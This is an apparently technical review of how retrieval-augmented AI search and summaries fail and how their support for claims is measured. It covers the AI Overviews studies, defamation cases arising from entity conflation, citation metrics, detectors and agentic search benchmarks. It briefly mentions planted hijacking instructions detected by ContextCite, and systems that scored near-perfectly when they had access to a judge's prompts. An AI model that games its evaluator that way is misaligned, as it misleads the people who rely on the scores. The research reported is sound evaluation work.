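The type of question made a large difference. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Retrieval is harder for changing stories, which need recent passages, and for disputed ones, which need several points of view, than for stable facts. Such stories are also easier to write about badly, and the study can't separate the two effects.

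These results are for assistants from mid-2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months. The reviewers were journalists judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, so they had expertise but also an interest in the result.

A newer test is more encouraging about chatbots. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes an experiment by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. The experiment tested resistance to known falsehoods, so it doesn't show whether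 an ordinary news summary is complete.

### Correct answers with unsupported details

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The AI company Oumi ran the test for the New York Times. Oumi searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Language models then judged whether each overview answered the question correctly and whether the cited text supported each of its claims.

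Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, about 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% did so without making unsupported claims. The other 52% added at least one claim that the cited text didn't support. Some of those claims may be true, because the test checked only the answer to the question against the facts.

The overviews made 4,876 claims, about three each, and the sources supported 67% of them. If every overview made three claims and each claim had an independent 67% chance of being supported, only 30% of overviews would be fully supported. The actual share was at least 39%, presumably because some overviews make fewer claims and unsupported claims tend to occur together.

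Support from the cited text was only a weak sign that an overview had answered correctly. The cited text supported roughly 68% of the claims in overviews that answered correctly and about half of the claims in those that didn't.

Gemini 3's answers were more accurate than Gemini 2's but less well supported. On 158 questions for which Oumi could compare the two versions, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. One possible explanation is that Gemini 3 relied more on its memory, which often contained the right answer. The test can't confirm this because nobody outside Google knows exactly what text the model received.

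For the same reason, the share of unsupported claims may be too high. Oumi checked each claim against the title, address and highlighted extract of each cited page, but Gemini may also have read the rest of the page or sources that it didn't cite. Oumi also left out overviews whose extracts it couldn't recover. The company promotes its platform for building models that check claims, so it has an interest in finding many unsupported ones. According to The Decoder, Google replied that the study had "serious holes". A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent what people usually search for.

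Even if some of the unsupported claims had evidence elsewhere, a reader who opened the cited extract wouldn't find it. The 39% is therefore a better measure of how often a reader can verify a whole overview than of how often Gemini invents facts.

### Mistaken identity in search summaries

In December 2025, a First Nation near Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because it had read a false claim online that he had convictions for sexual offences. A Google AI Overview had combined his biography with that of another man with the same surname, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The First Nation apologised and said that MacIsaac would be welcome to perform there in future.

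MacIsaac has said that the claims came from online articles about the other man. If so, the search found articles about the wrong person, and the generator attached their contents to the fiddler, as in the Vargstrøm example. The articles themselves may have been accurate. Google's statement mentioned cases in which its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context", which suggests an error by the generator, but the search probably contributed too. Days later, a query combining MacIsaac's name with a town connected to the other man still produced a false statement about a conviction. Including the town would have made articles about the other man a better match for the query.

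According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million. He argues that Google is liable for the defective design of its AI Overviews and should have known that they could return false information. No court has yet tested these claims.

Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of error entity conflation and notes that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. In one ruling, a Munich court found that Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. Google is contesting the ruling, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. False information about a person can also be deliberate. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, describes an FBI case against a man who allegedly manipulated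 AI Overviews to support his claim to be a professional American football player.

Another lawsuit involves a possible mix-up and an alleged false citation. James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and later as the murderer of three women. His complaint says that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. The allegations are unproven, and it isn't clear whether Google's system confused him with someone else. If the complaint is right, a reader could have caught the false citation by checking the Wikipedia article, but wouldn't have learned there where the claim came from.

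## How to check whether a summary is supported

A support check has four steps: split the summary into claims, find the passage each claim depends on, judge whether the claim follows from that passage, and add up the results. The check requires a finished text, unlike a sufficiency test, which can run before the model writes anything.

Take the invented cellist Elin Vargstrøm again. The retrieved context consists of her orchestra's undated web page, a 2018 newspaper article about a possible Bach recording, and a 2016 article about a court fining an accountant of the same name. This time the system writes four sentences and adds citations:

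| Sentence | Cited passages | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elin Vargstrøm is a cellist who was born in Bodø in 1974. | Orchestra's page, 2018 article | 3 of 3 |
| 2. She leads the cello section of a chamber orchestra in Tromsø. | Orchestra's page | 1 of 1 |
| 3. She studied in Oslo. | None | 0 of 1 |
| 4. In 2018 a newspaper reported that she might record Bach's cello suites, two years after a court fined her for tax fraud. | 2018 article, 2016 article | 1 of 2 |

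Sentence 1 contains three claims, about her profession, birthplace and year of birth. In total, the passages support five of the seven claims, or 71%.

Splitting sentences into claims helps with sentence 4, which mixes a supported claim with an unsupported one. But a claim can become ambiguous when a program takes it out of context. If the program replaces the pronoun in "A court fined her" with a name, the 2016 article supports the result, "A court fined Elin Vargstrøm", although the summary is about a different woman. To avoid this, the program would have to write "the cellist Elin Vargstrøm", using a detail from sentence 1. Judging whole sentences in the context of the summary also avoids this problem, but then sentence 4 gets a single verdict for two claims.

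### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, defined two measures that work on whole sentences. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, read together, fully support. If $C_i$ is the set of passages cited for sentence $s_i$, and $\phi$ is 1 when the passages support the sentence and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ sentences

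$$\text{citation recall}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(C_i,s_i)$$

A sentence without citations scores 0. In the example, only sentences 1 and 2 have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help. A citation fails if its sentence lacks full support. It also fails if it is superfluous, meaning that its passage can't support the sentence alone but the other cited passages can. Two of the summary's five citations pass: those to the orchestra's page in sentences 1 and 2. The citation to the 2018 article in sentence 1 is superfluous, and both citations in sentence 4 fail because the claim about tax fraud is unsupported. Precision is therefore 2/5, or 40%.

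The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST, scores support more leniently. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe a scale that gives 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for no support. Precision is the total points divided by the number of citations judged, and recall is the total points divided by the number of sentences. The judges read only the first citation in each sentence, because systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence and reading them all would have cost too much.

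By these rules, the Vargstrøm summary gets 1 point each for sentences 1 and 2 and half a point for sentence 4. Its precision is 2.5/3, or 83%, and its recall is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The summary loses half a point for the false claim about tax fraud, and nobody opens the article the claim came from.

Published scores also depend on such choices. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), the same answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model score 55% for citation precision under Gao and colleagues' definition and 77% under another. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, including the average precision of 74.5% that human judges gave four AI search engines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023).

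A system can also score almost perfectly on support without writing a useful summary. Gao and colleagues returned the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited that same passage. These answers were almost fully supported, so they also measure fluency and correctness.

### Entailment models, fact-checkers and language models as judges

Automatic checks usually use an entailment model, a network trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Gao and colleagues used one with 11 billion parameters. More specialised fact-checkers, such as AlignScore and MiniCheck, are trained on examples of supported and unsupported claims. A general-purpose language model can also be given the sentence and the passages and asked whether the passages support the sentence.

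*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared these methods on the same sentences. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a method rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. RAGTruth contains summaries and answers, TofuEval meeting summaries, and RAGBench mostly short answers to questions. The last two rows show tests that remove passages.

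| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge (14 billion parameters) | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Removing the whole context | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

The judge was the most accurate on all three sets, but it used about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck, which was nearly as accurate on RAGTruth. MiniCheck seems the better choice for anyone whose documents resemble its training data. A sentence's improbability under the scoring model, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, was a weak guide to whether the sentence was supported, with an AUC of 0.657 on RAGTruth.

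Even a checker with an AUC of 0.85 leaves human reviewers a lot of work. If the suspicion scores of supported and unsupported sentences follow bell curves of equal width, it could catch about 77% of unsupported sentences while wrongly flagging 23% of supported ones. About 13% of the RAGTruth test sentences were unsupported, so out of every 1,000 test sentences, the checker would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 200. In ordinary use, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, because Bouke chose the sample so that half of the answers contained a hallucination.

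### Removing the passage

A different kind of test measures whether a sentence depends on the retrieved text at all. A program scores the finished sentence twice with a language model, once with the retrieved context in the input and once without it. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, let $a_i$ be the probability of token $i$ with the context and $b_i$ its probability without it, both given the words before that token. The gap is the average difference between their logarithms:

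$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

If "Askvoll" has a probability of 0.8 with Arve Furset's biography in the input and 0.01 without it, that token contributes log(0.8/0.01), or about 4.4. An invented detail with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 contributes only about 0.2. A sentence with a small average gap is suspicious because the model would have been almost as likely to write it without the evidence.

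The method needs no specially trained checker, and the scoring model can be different from the one that wrote the answer. Bouke found that a scoring model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.717 on RAGTruth with about a forty-seventh of the judge's computation. Compared with MiniCheck, however, it saves less than half the computation and is much less accurate. Giving every sentence the gap of its whole answer, instead of its own, lowered the AUC of the 14-billion-parameter scorer from 0.745 to 0.690.

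The program can also remove one part of the context at a time to find the part that a sentence depends on most. Three annotators checked the parts it selected for 120 supported sentences and judged that 58% fully supported the sentence and another 24.5% partly supported it.

The gap can be wrong in both directions. If the scoring model has already learned a fact, removing the passage barely changes the sentence's probability, so a supported sentence looks unsupported. This probably explains much of the poor result on RAGBench, although that set also has the longest contexts, and Bouke had to cut some of them short. Removing one passage also has little effect when another contains the same fact. An unsupported sentence can look supported because removing context on the same topic can make the sentence less likely.

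### Causes and supporting evidence

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that cause a model to write a statement from the sources that support it. The 2016 article about the accountant caused the sentence about Vargstrøm's fine but doesn't support it. An entailment model would show only that support is missing, whereas a removal test could lead an engineer to that article.

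ContextCite deletes random sets of sentences from the context and records how the probability $f$ of the statement changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{f}{1-f}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed in the context and 0 if it didn't. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much that sentence contributed. If keeping one sentence raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, its weight is about 4.4. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero. As a result, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, though each one requires an extra run of the model. Deleting a sentence can also change whom "she" refers to in the next one, which distorts the weights.

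Cohen-Wang and colleagues then gave Llama 3 only the most influential sentences and asked it whether its answer was correct. Llama 3 distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better this way than when it reread the whole context. When they planted instructions meant to hijack the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

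When a program adds a citation after the answer is finished, a reader can use it to verify the claim if the passage supports it, but the citation is no evidence that the model used the passage. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer ambiguous factual questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. These answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, nearly as many as the 40.4% in answers written from retrieved passages, but their citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6%.

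### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it is drawing on memory instead of the passages. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, compute two kinds of score for each word the model writes:

- The context score covers attention heads that tend to copy. For each head, the program takes the tenth of the context tokens that receive the most attention and measures how similar their internal vectors are to the vector of the word being written.
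- The memory score covers feed-forward layers, which seem to store many of the model's facts. The program translates the model's state before and after a layer into predictions of the next word and measures how much the layer changed them.

ReDeEP adds up the memory scores and subtracts the context scores, using weights fitted to labelled examples, and treats a high total as a sign of hallucination. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the copying heads and strengthened the memory layers. These changes affected the probability of truthful answers much more than the same changes did elsewhere in the network.

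The better of ReDeEP's two versions reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.82 on RAGTruth for three Llama models, about 0.02 to 0.04 above the best earlier method for each. These figures are for whole answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Bouke's sentence-level figures. The method also assumes that using memory is a bad sign. But "She studied in Oslo" came from memory and is true, while the sentence about the fine came from the context.

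### Filtering passages by conformal prediction

*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) combines a filter before the answer with a check after it. The paper is by Geissler, Carella and colleagues at Volkswagen and the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

The filter uses conformal prediction, a way of choosing a threshold with a known error rate. The developers take a set of calibration questions, whose correct passages they know, and record the retrieval scores of those passages. For a 10% error rate, they set the threshold so that about 10% of the correct passages score below it. The system then discards every passage that scores below the threshold. If new questions resemble the calibration questions, a correct passage has about a 90% chance of being kept.

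Wrong passages that score highly also survive, so if there are many of them, fewer than 90% of the surviving passages may be correct. The paper's formula, however, states the guarantee as if 90% of the surviving passages were correct. The guarantee also applies only to passages in the retriever's top ten, so it doesn't cover a biography that was never retrieved.

Filtering made Llama 3's answers more consistent with the reference material on some datasets and less consistent on others, as judged by a language model. The share of consistent answers rose from 53.0% to 59.5% on expert questions and from 51.6% to 57.1% on legal contracts. On two sets of financial questions, it fell from 59.7% to 49.5% and from 65.3% to 49.7%. The BM25 retriever often failed to find the right passage for those financial questions, and the filter then frequently removed every passage. Geissler and colleagues recommend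 measuring how often the filter keeps at least one passage before relying on the method.

Their check after the answer measures how much attention the model gave each retrieved passage while writing, as a share of its total attention to the retrieved passages and the text already written. A small classifier learns which patterns accompany inconsistent answers. Its AUC is up to 0.77, meaning that in up to 77% of pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent answer, it gives the inconsistent one the worse score. The paper's summary describes this as detecting inconsistent answers "with a chance of up to 77%", but the figure doesn't mean that the classifier catches 77% of them.

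Including attention to the instructions and the question raised the best AUC to 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still prefer the version without it, because the higher-scoring one might learn, for example, that financial questions tend to go wrong, and nothing about the evidence. When they tested classifiers on datasets not used in training, performance fell by up to 16%.

### How well human and model judges agree

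All these scores depend on labels from people or from models used in their place. For TREC 2024, Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of NIST's trained judges on answers from 45 systems. Across 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage, GPT-4o and the judges chose the same label (full, partial or no support) 56% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, given how often each used the three labels. GPT-4o chose "no support" less often than the judges did, for 18% of the pairs compared with 35%. On other topics, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement was 72%, perhaps partly because the label influenced them.

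The human labels weren't always better than GPT-4o's. Another person re-examined 537 disagreements without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. Where the original judge had worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence or confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists. People missed evidence in the middle of passages. One judge accepted a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles although the cited passage didn't support it, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that such judges relied on what they already knew.

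Human and GPT-4o scores agree much better on the ranking of whole systems. Their rank correlation was above 0.79, which means they put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. A model judge therefore seems adequate for choosing between two systems, but much less so for deciding whether a particular sentence about a real person is supported.

Model judges may also make the same mistakes as the generator. When Llama 3.1 judged the disputed pairs, it agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the original human judges. This suggests that using a judge from a different model family only partly solves the problem, so developers can also have people check a sample. Tuning a system to its judge can also inflate its scores. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained near-perfect scores from a model judge when their system had access to parts of the evaluation,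 such as the judge's prompts or the list of expected facts.

### Support and completeness in TREC 2025

In the next round, systems wrote answers of up to 400 words to longer requests, such as one about the effects of sport on society. The table shows five entries from *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). The support columns give weighted recall on 17 requests, judged by people and by the open model GPT-OSS 120B. The last column gives the share of essential facts that human judges found in the answers to 22 requests.

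| Entry | Support, judged by people | Support, judged by the model | Essential facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The best-supported entry was the least complete of the 20 that people checked for essential facts, and the most complete entry scored less than half as high on support. But some entries that scored below 0.1 on support were also incomplete, with only about a quarter of the essential facts. The support scores of the more complete entries may be too low, because a sentence that combines several sources can't get full marks when the judges read only its first citation.

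### Checking against the whole corpus

Checking a summary against the retrieved text can't reveal whether that text is wrong or incomplete. The outdated sentence about Vargstrøm's post in Tromsø passes every test described here. Bouke's reply is to show readers the passage so that they can judge the source themselves. That helps if they notice that the page has no date, but it doesn't show them an article that the retriever missed.

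Searching the rest of the corpus for each claim could find that article. A search for "Elin Vargstrøm leads the cello section of a chamber orchestra in Tromsø" might return the report of her move to Bergen, even though the original request for a career summary didn't. It might also find evidence that she studied in Oslo, and the system could then keep that sentence and add a citation. The system would need further searches to find important facts that the summary omits, because no claim in the summary leads to them.

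Comparing every claim with every passage is impractical. Checking a 20-claim summary against DPR's 21 million passages would require 420 million comparisons, which would take one processor about 49 days at a hundredth of a second each. Retrieving 20 passages per claim reduces the number to 400, but the check then depends on a retriever again. If the retriever's index represents the cellist badly, the second search may miss the same article as the first, so it helps to use a different method for the second search, such as BM25 if the first was dense.

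If a summary says someone studied in Oslo and the checker finds no evidence for it, the claim may still be true, because the corpus may not cover her studies. When two passages conflict, the checker has to decide which is newer or more reliable, and an entailment model can't do that if neither passage is dated.

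## Whether repeated search repairs weak retrieval

Current assistants usually search several times for a hard question, so one failed search doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. The model writes a query, reads the results, works out what is missing and writes another query. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or when it reaches a step limit. Researchers call a language model that works in such a loop an agent.

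### A two-step question

*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" The agent first searches for the director and finds Chris Columbus. It then searches for his birthplace, finds Pennsylvania and answers "the United States". A single search would struggle because the question doesn't contain Columbus's name, which the second search needs.

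Suppose the first search instead returns a page on the 2021 sequel *Home Sweet Home Alone*, directed by Dan Mazer. The agent searches for Mazer's birthplace, finds a biography and answers "the United Kingdom". Every step after the first works properly, since the biography is accurate, relevant to the second query and sufficient to answer it. To find the error, a checker has to go back to the first step and notice that no passage names Mazer as the director of *Home Alone*.

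The second search can also go wrong by itself, since "Chris Columbus birthplace" may return the explorer from Genoa. Here the loop has an advantage over a single search, because by then the agent can add "film director" to the query.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a question whose answer was the mountain bluebird, the official bird of Idaho. The state had to be identified from clues, one of which said that it borders a region of a neighbouring country. The agent GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the state could be outside the US, settled on Uttarakhand in India and interpreted the remaining clues to fit. After 38 searches it answered "Himalayan monal". Another agent, Kimi K2.6, checked one candidate state after another and reached Idaho after 37 searches.

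### The argument that the retriever no longer matters

*Home Alone* is an easy case for a capable model, and some researchers now ask whether such a model needs a good retriever at all. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), for example, asks whether BM25 is enough. The argument that it is rests on four premises:

- An agent can rewrite a failed query until one finds the right document.
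- It can recognise that document among poor results, so their order hardly matters.
- It stops searching when its evidence is sufficient, and not before.
- Extra searches cost little.

If all four were true, changing the retriever would change the number of searches but not the accuracy of the answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark that can test this. It uses 830 questions from BrowseComp, a set of very hard questions for web-search agents, and a fixed corpus that people checked to make sure it contained all the evidence. The corpus has 100,195 documents, including many chosen because they look relevant but don't help. Each search returns five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens.

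| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding | Searches with BM25 | Searches with Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |

Every model answered more accurately with the dense retriever than with BM25, and used fewer searches. The dense retriever cut GPT-5's share of wrong or missing answers from 44% to 30%. But the choice of model mattered even more, since GPT-5 with BM25 beat GPT-4.1 with the dense retriever by 20 points. Capable models also made up for part of BM25's weakness. Switching to the dense retriever more than doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but raised GPT-5's by only a quarter.

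Rewriting queries clearly makes up for much of a retriever's weakness. When Chen, Ma and colleagues used the whole question as a single query, BM25's top five documents included only 1.2% of the evidence. Over a series of searches, GPT-5 found 61.7% of it with BM25 and 79.0% with the dense retriever, so even 23 searches didn't close the gap between the two retrievers.

These models are from 2025, but the choice of retriever also matters in newer tests. In *AgentIR* (2026), the agent Tongyi DeepResearch answered 34.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with BM25 and 44.7% with Agentic-R, a retriever trained for agents. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 beats dense retrievers on the paper's own questions. *SAGE* points out that BrowseComp-Plus favours dense retrieval because most answers appear near the start of a document and the dense index covers only the first 4,096 tokens, while BM25 indexes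 the whole document. Which retriever is better therefore depends on the corpus.

The choice of retriever matters much less for easier questions. With the S2G-RAG system, switching between BM25 and a dense retriever changed exact match by less than 3 points on three sets of questions about Wikipedia. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), an agent looking for the files to change in a software project did about equally well with every search tool, but replacing its language model made a large difference.

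The second premise, that agents recognise the right document, is doubtful. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer first in the search results of two agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron. The agents opened a page with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. In a separate test, showing 20 results per search instead of five increased the share of answer-bearing documents found by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 points.

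Capable models also rarely answer correctly without a document that contains the answer. Liu and colleagues ran six agents with the same retriever and looked at the 366 questions for which some agents found such a document and others didn't. Agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Liu and colleagues conclude that missed evidence is a failure of the queries and not of the retriever, because agents with identical search tools found between 52% and 79% of the answer-bearing documents. That range shows that better queries help, but the BrowseComp-Plus results show that a better retriever helps too.

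### Keyword tools and vector search

Coding agents often search with grep, a command that lists every line containing a given string. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 this kind of tool instead of vector search. Its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 69.0% to 80.0%, and the cost per question fell from about $1.73 to $1.22.

In a test on 100 questions with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, the agent with command-line tools answered 73% correctly, compared with 45% for vector search. It did so despite finding only 28.0% of the documents containing the answers, compared with 56.7% for vector search. Once it found a useful document, it could search inside it for a phrase, read the surrounding lines and use a new name in its next search. With BM25, a keyword search that returned only the beginnings of documents, the same model scored 32%.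 The difference therefore depended less on whether the search used words or vectors than on how closely the agent could examine the text.

This approach doesn't scale well. When Li, Zhang and colleagues enlarged the corpus to 400,000 documents, accuracy fell to 37.5% and the average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 122.4. A vector index is less affected by corpus size. When Chen, Ma and colleagues expanded the corpus to 9.8 million documents, the share of evidence in the dense retriever's top five results fell only from 14.5% to 11.6%.

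Smaller comparisons also tend to favour keyword search. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found grep generally more accurate than vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, but the scores depended strongly on the software that ran the agent. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which tests questions about a single document, BM25 answered 51.0% correctly and dense retrieval 15.7%, which rose to 35.3% after tuning. It is hard for an agent to choose the better tool for each query in advance. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, BM25 won on about a quarter of the queries, but neither trained classifiers nor language models could predict which ones.

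### Long inputs instead of retrieval

Current models can't read the whole BrowseComp-Plus corpus at once, so they still need a retriever. At four characters per token, the corpus is about 800 million tokens, several hundred times more than they accept. The documents collected for one question, about 82 including the misleading ones, total roughly 660,000 tokens, which some current models could read at once. These models could therefore read a shortlist of that size without ranking it, but a retriever would still have to select the shortlist from the corpus.

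Even older models do well when they are given all the evidence. When Chen, Ma and colleagues put it in the input, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%, compared with 10.4%. With the evidence supplied, Qwen3-32B scored 10.2 points below GPT-4.1, and half of this gap would have closed if the evidence had always fitted into its input.

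Repeated search also makes inputs long, because the results accumulate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, search results took up 66% to 85% of the agents' inputs. In the same tests, 38% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs ended without an answer, mostly because the input overflowed.

### When to stop

An agent can stop searching before it has the evidence it needs, or continue after its searches stop finding any. The simplest remedy is to use the model's answers to decide when to stop. *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) adds one passage at a time and stops when the model gives the same answer twice in a row and that answer's estimated probability of being right is above 0.25. One question asks for the title of a 1979 Shakespeare film with a certain poet in the cast. The model answered "Titus Andronicus" after one passage and "The Tempest" after both the second and third, so it stopped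 with the right answer.

On average, the rule kept 94.8% of the score of a fixed five rounds while using 62.6% of the model calls. The model's own confidence ratings would not have worked instead, because 96.5% of them were 5, the top mark. However, all the passages came from one fixed ranking and the model never wrote a new query, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that might search for the wrong person.

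Other systems check the retrieved passages to decide whether to search again. After each search, S2G-RAG uses a small model to judge whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, to identify what is missing. For the *Home Alone* question, the missing fact would be Chris Columbus's country of birth, which would then become part of the next query. With BM25, S2G-RAG reached 43.3% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 32.7% for an earlier system that also judged when to stop.

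*HALT* (2026) forces an agent to keep searching when its evidence doesn't cover the question. On 511 HotpotQA questions where the agent had stopped too early, this raised exact match from 16.2% to 32.3%. Using the whole search budget gave 31.1%, so searching further once the evidence covered the question gained nothing. Most of the improvement came from questions where the agent found the missing evidence.

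### Locking on to an early mistake

Repeating a search helps only if the new query can find passages that earlier ones missed. DPR's top-20 accuracy on birthplace questions is 25.4%. If each query succeeded independently at that rate, ten queries would find the passage about 95% of the time, but real queries aren't independent. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes an agent that searched 12 times with very different wordings. The 60 results included only 28 different documents, none of which covered the two most important aspects of the question.

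Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, uses the term "retrieval-state lock-in" for when a system keeps retrieving the same wrong material, or nothing useful, so its answers are consistent but wrong. One example is a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The expected answer is Seti I, but the retriever settled on Ramesses II, and the system gave his name all five times.

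Agreement between repeated answers is a common measure of confidence, but it can't detect errors that a model repeats every time. In Julka's tests with dense retrieval, all five sampled answers agreed in 59% of the errors. That figure is an upper limit on the share of errors caused by lock-in, since a model can also repeat a wrong answer when it has good evidence. When answers were accepted only if separate checks of the answer, the passages and the retrieval all passed, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 91.9%, but only 7.7% of answers qualified.

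The agent's own beliefs can have the same effect. According to *NoteVQA* (2026), agents that did worse with search often adopted a wrong hypothesis early, then looked for evidence to support it rather than evidence against it. Pagadala and colleagues tested this by putting a model's earlier wrong answer back into the conversation. When the model could search, this raised the share of runs that ended in the same wrong answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Overall accuracy didn't clearly fall, so the earlier answer seems mainly to have changed which mistake the agents made.

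They also tested the models without search, by giving them passages that contained the right answer. In this test, a confidently stated earlier mistake cut Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2% to 57.2%, but changed the accuracy of three other models by at most 2 points. This lock-in is therefore a weakness of particular models and not an unavoidable result of searching in a loop.

### What the searches cost

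More searching doesn't generally mean better answers. The table lists the median number of searches and the median length of the final input for each of Liu and colleagues' six agents.

| Agent | Correct | Searches | Final input (tokens) | Ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 52,000 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 68,000 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 72,000 | 0.7% |
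| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 19 | 66,000 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 84,000 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 86,000 | 12.8% |

The most accurate agent searched least, but this doesn't show that searching does harm, because an agent that can't find the answer keeps searching. Between 77% and 94% of each agent's searches found no new evidence. A limit of 20 searches would have kept at most 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers.

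The model also processes more tokens than the final input contains, because it reprocesses the earlier results at each step. If every search adds five 512-token extracts, the input reaches 51,200 tokens after 20 searches, but the model has by then processed about 538,000. Storing intermediate computation avoids much of this repeated work.

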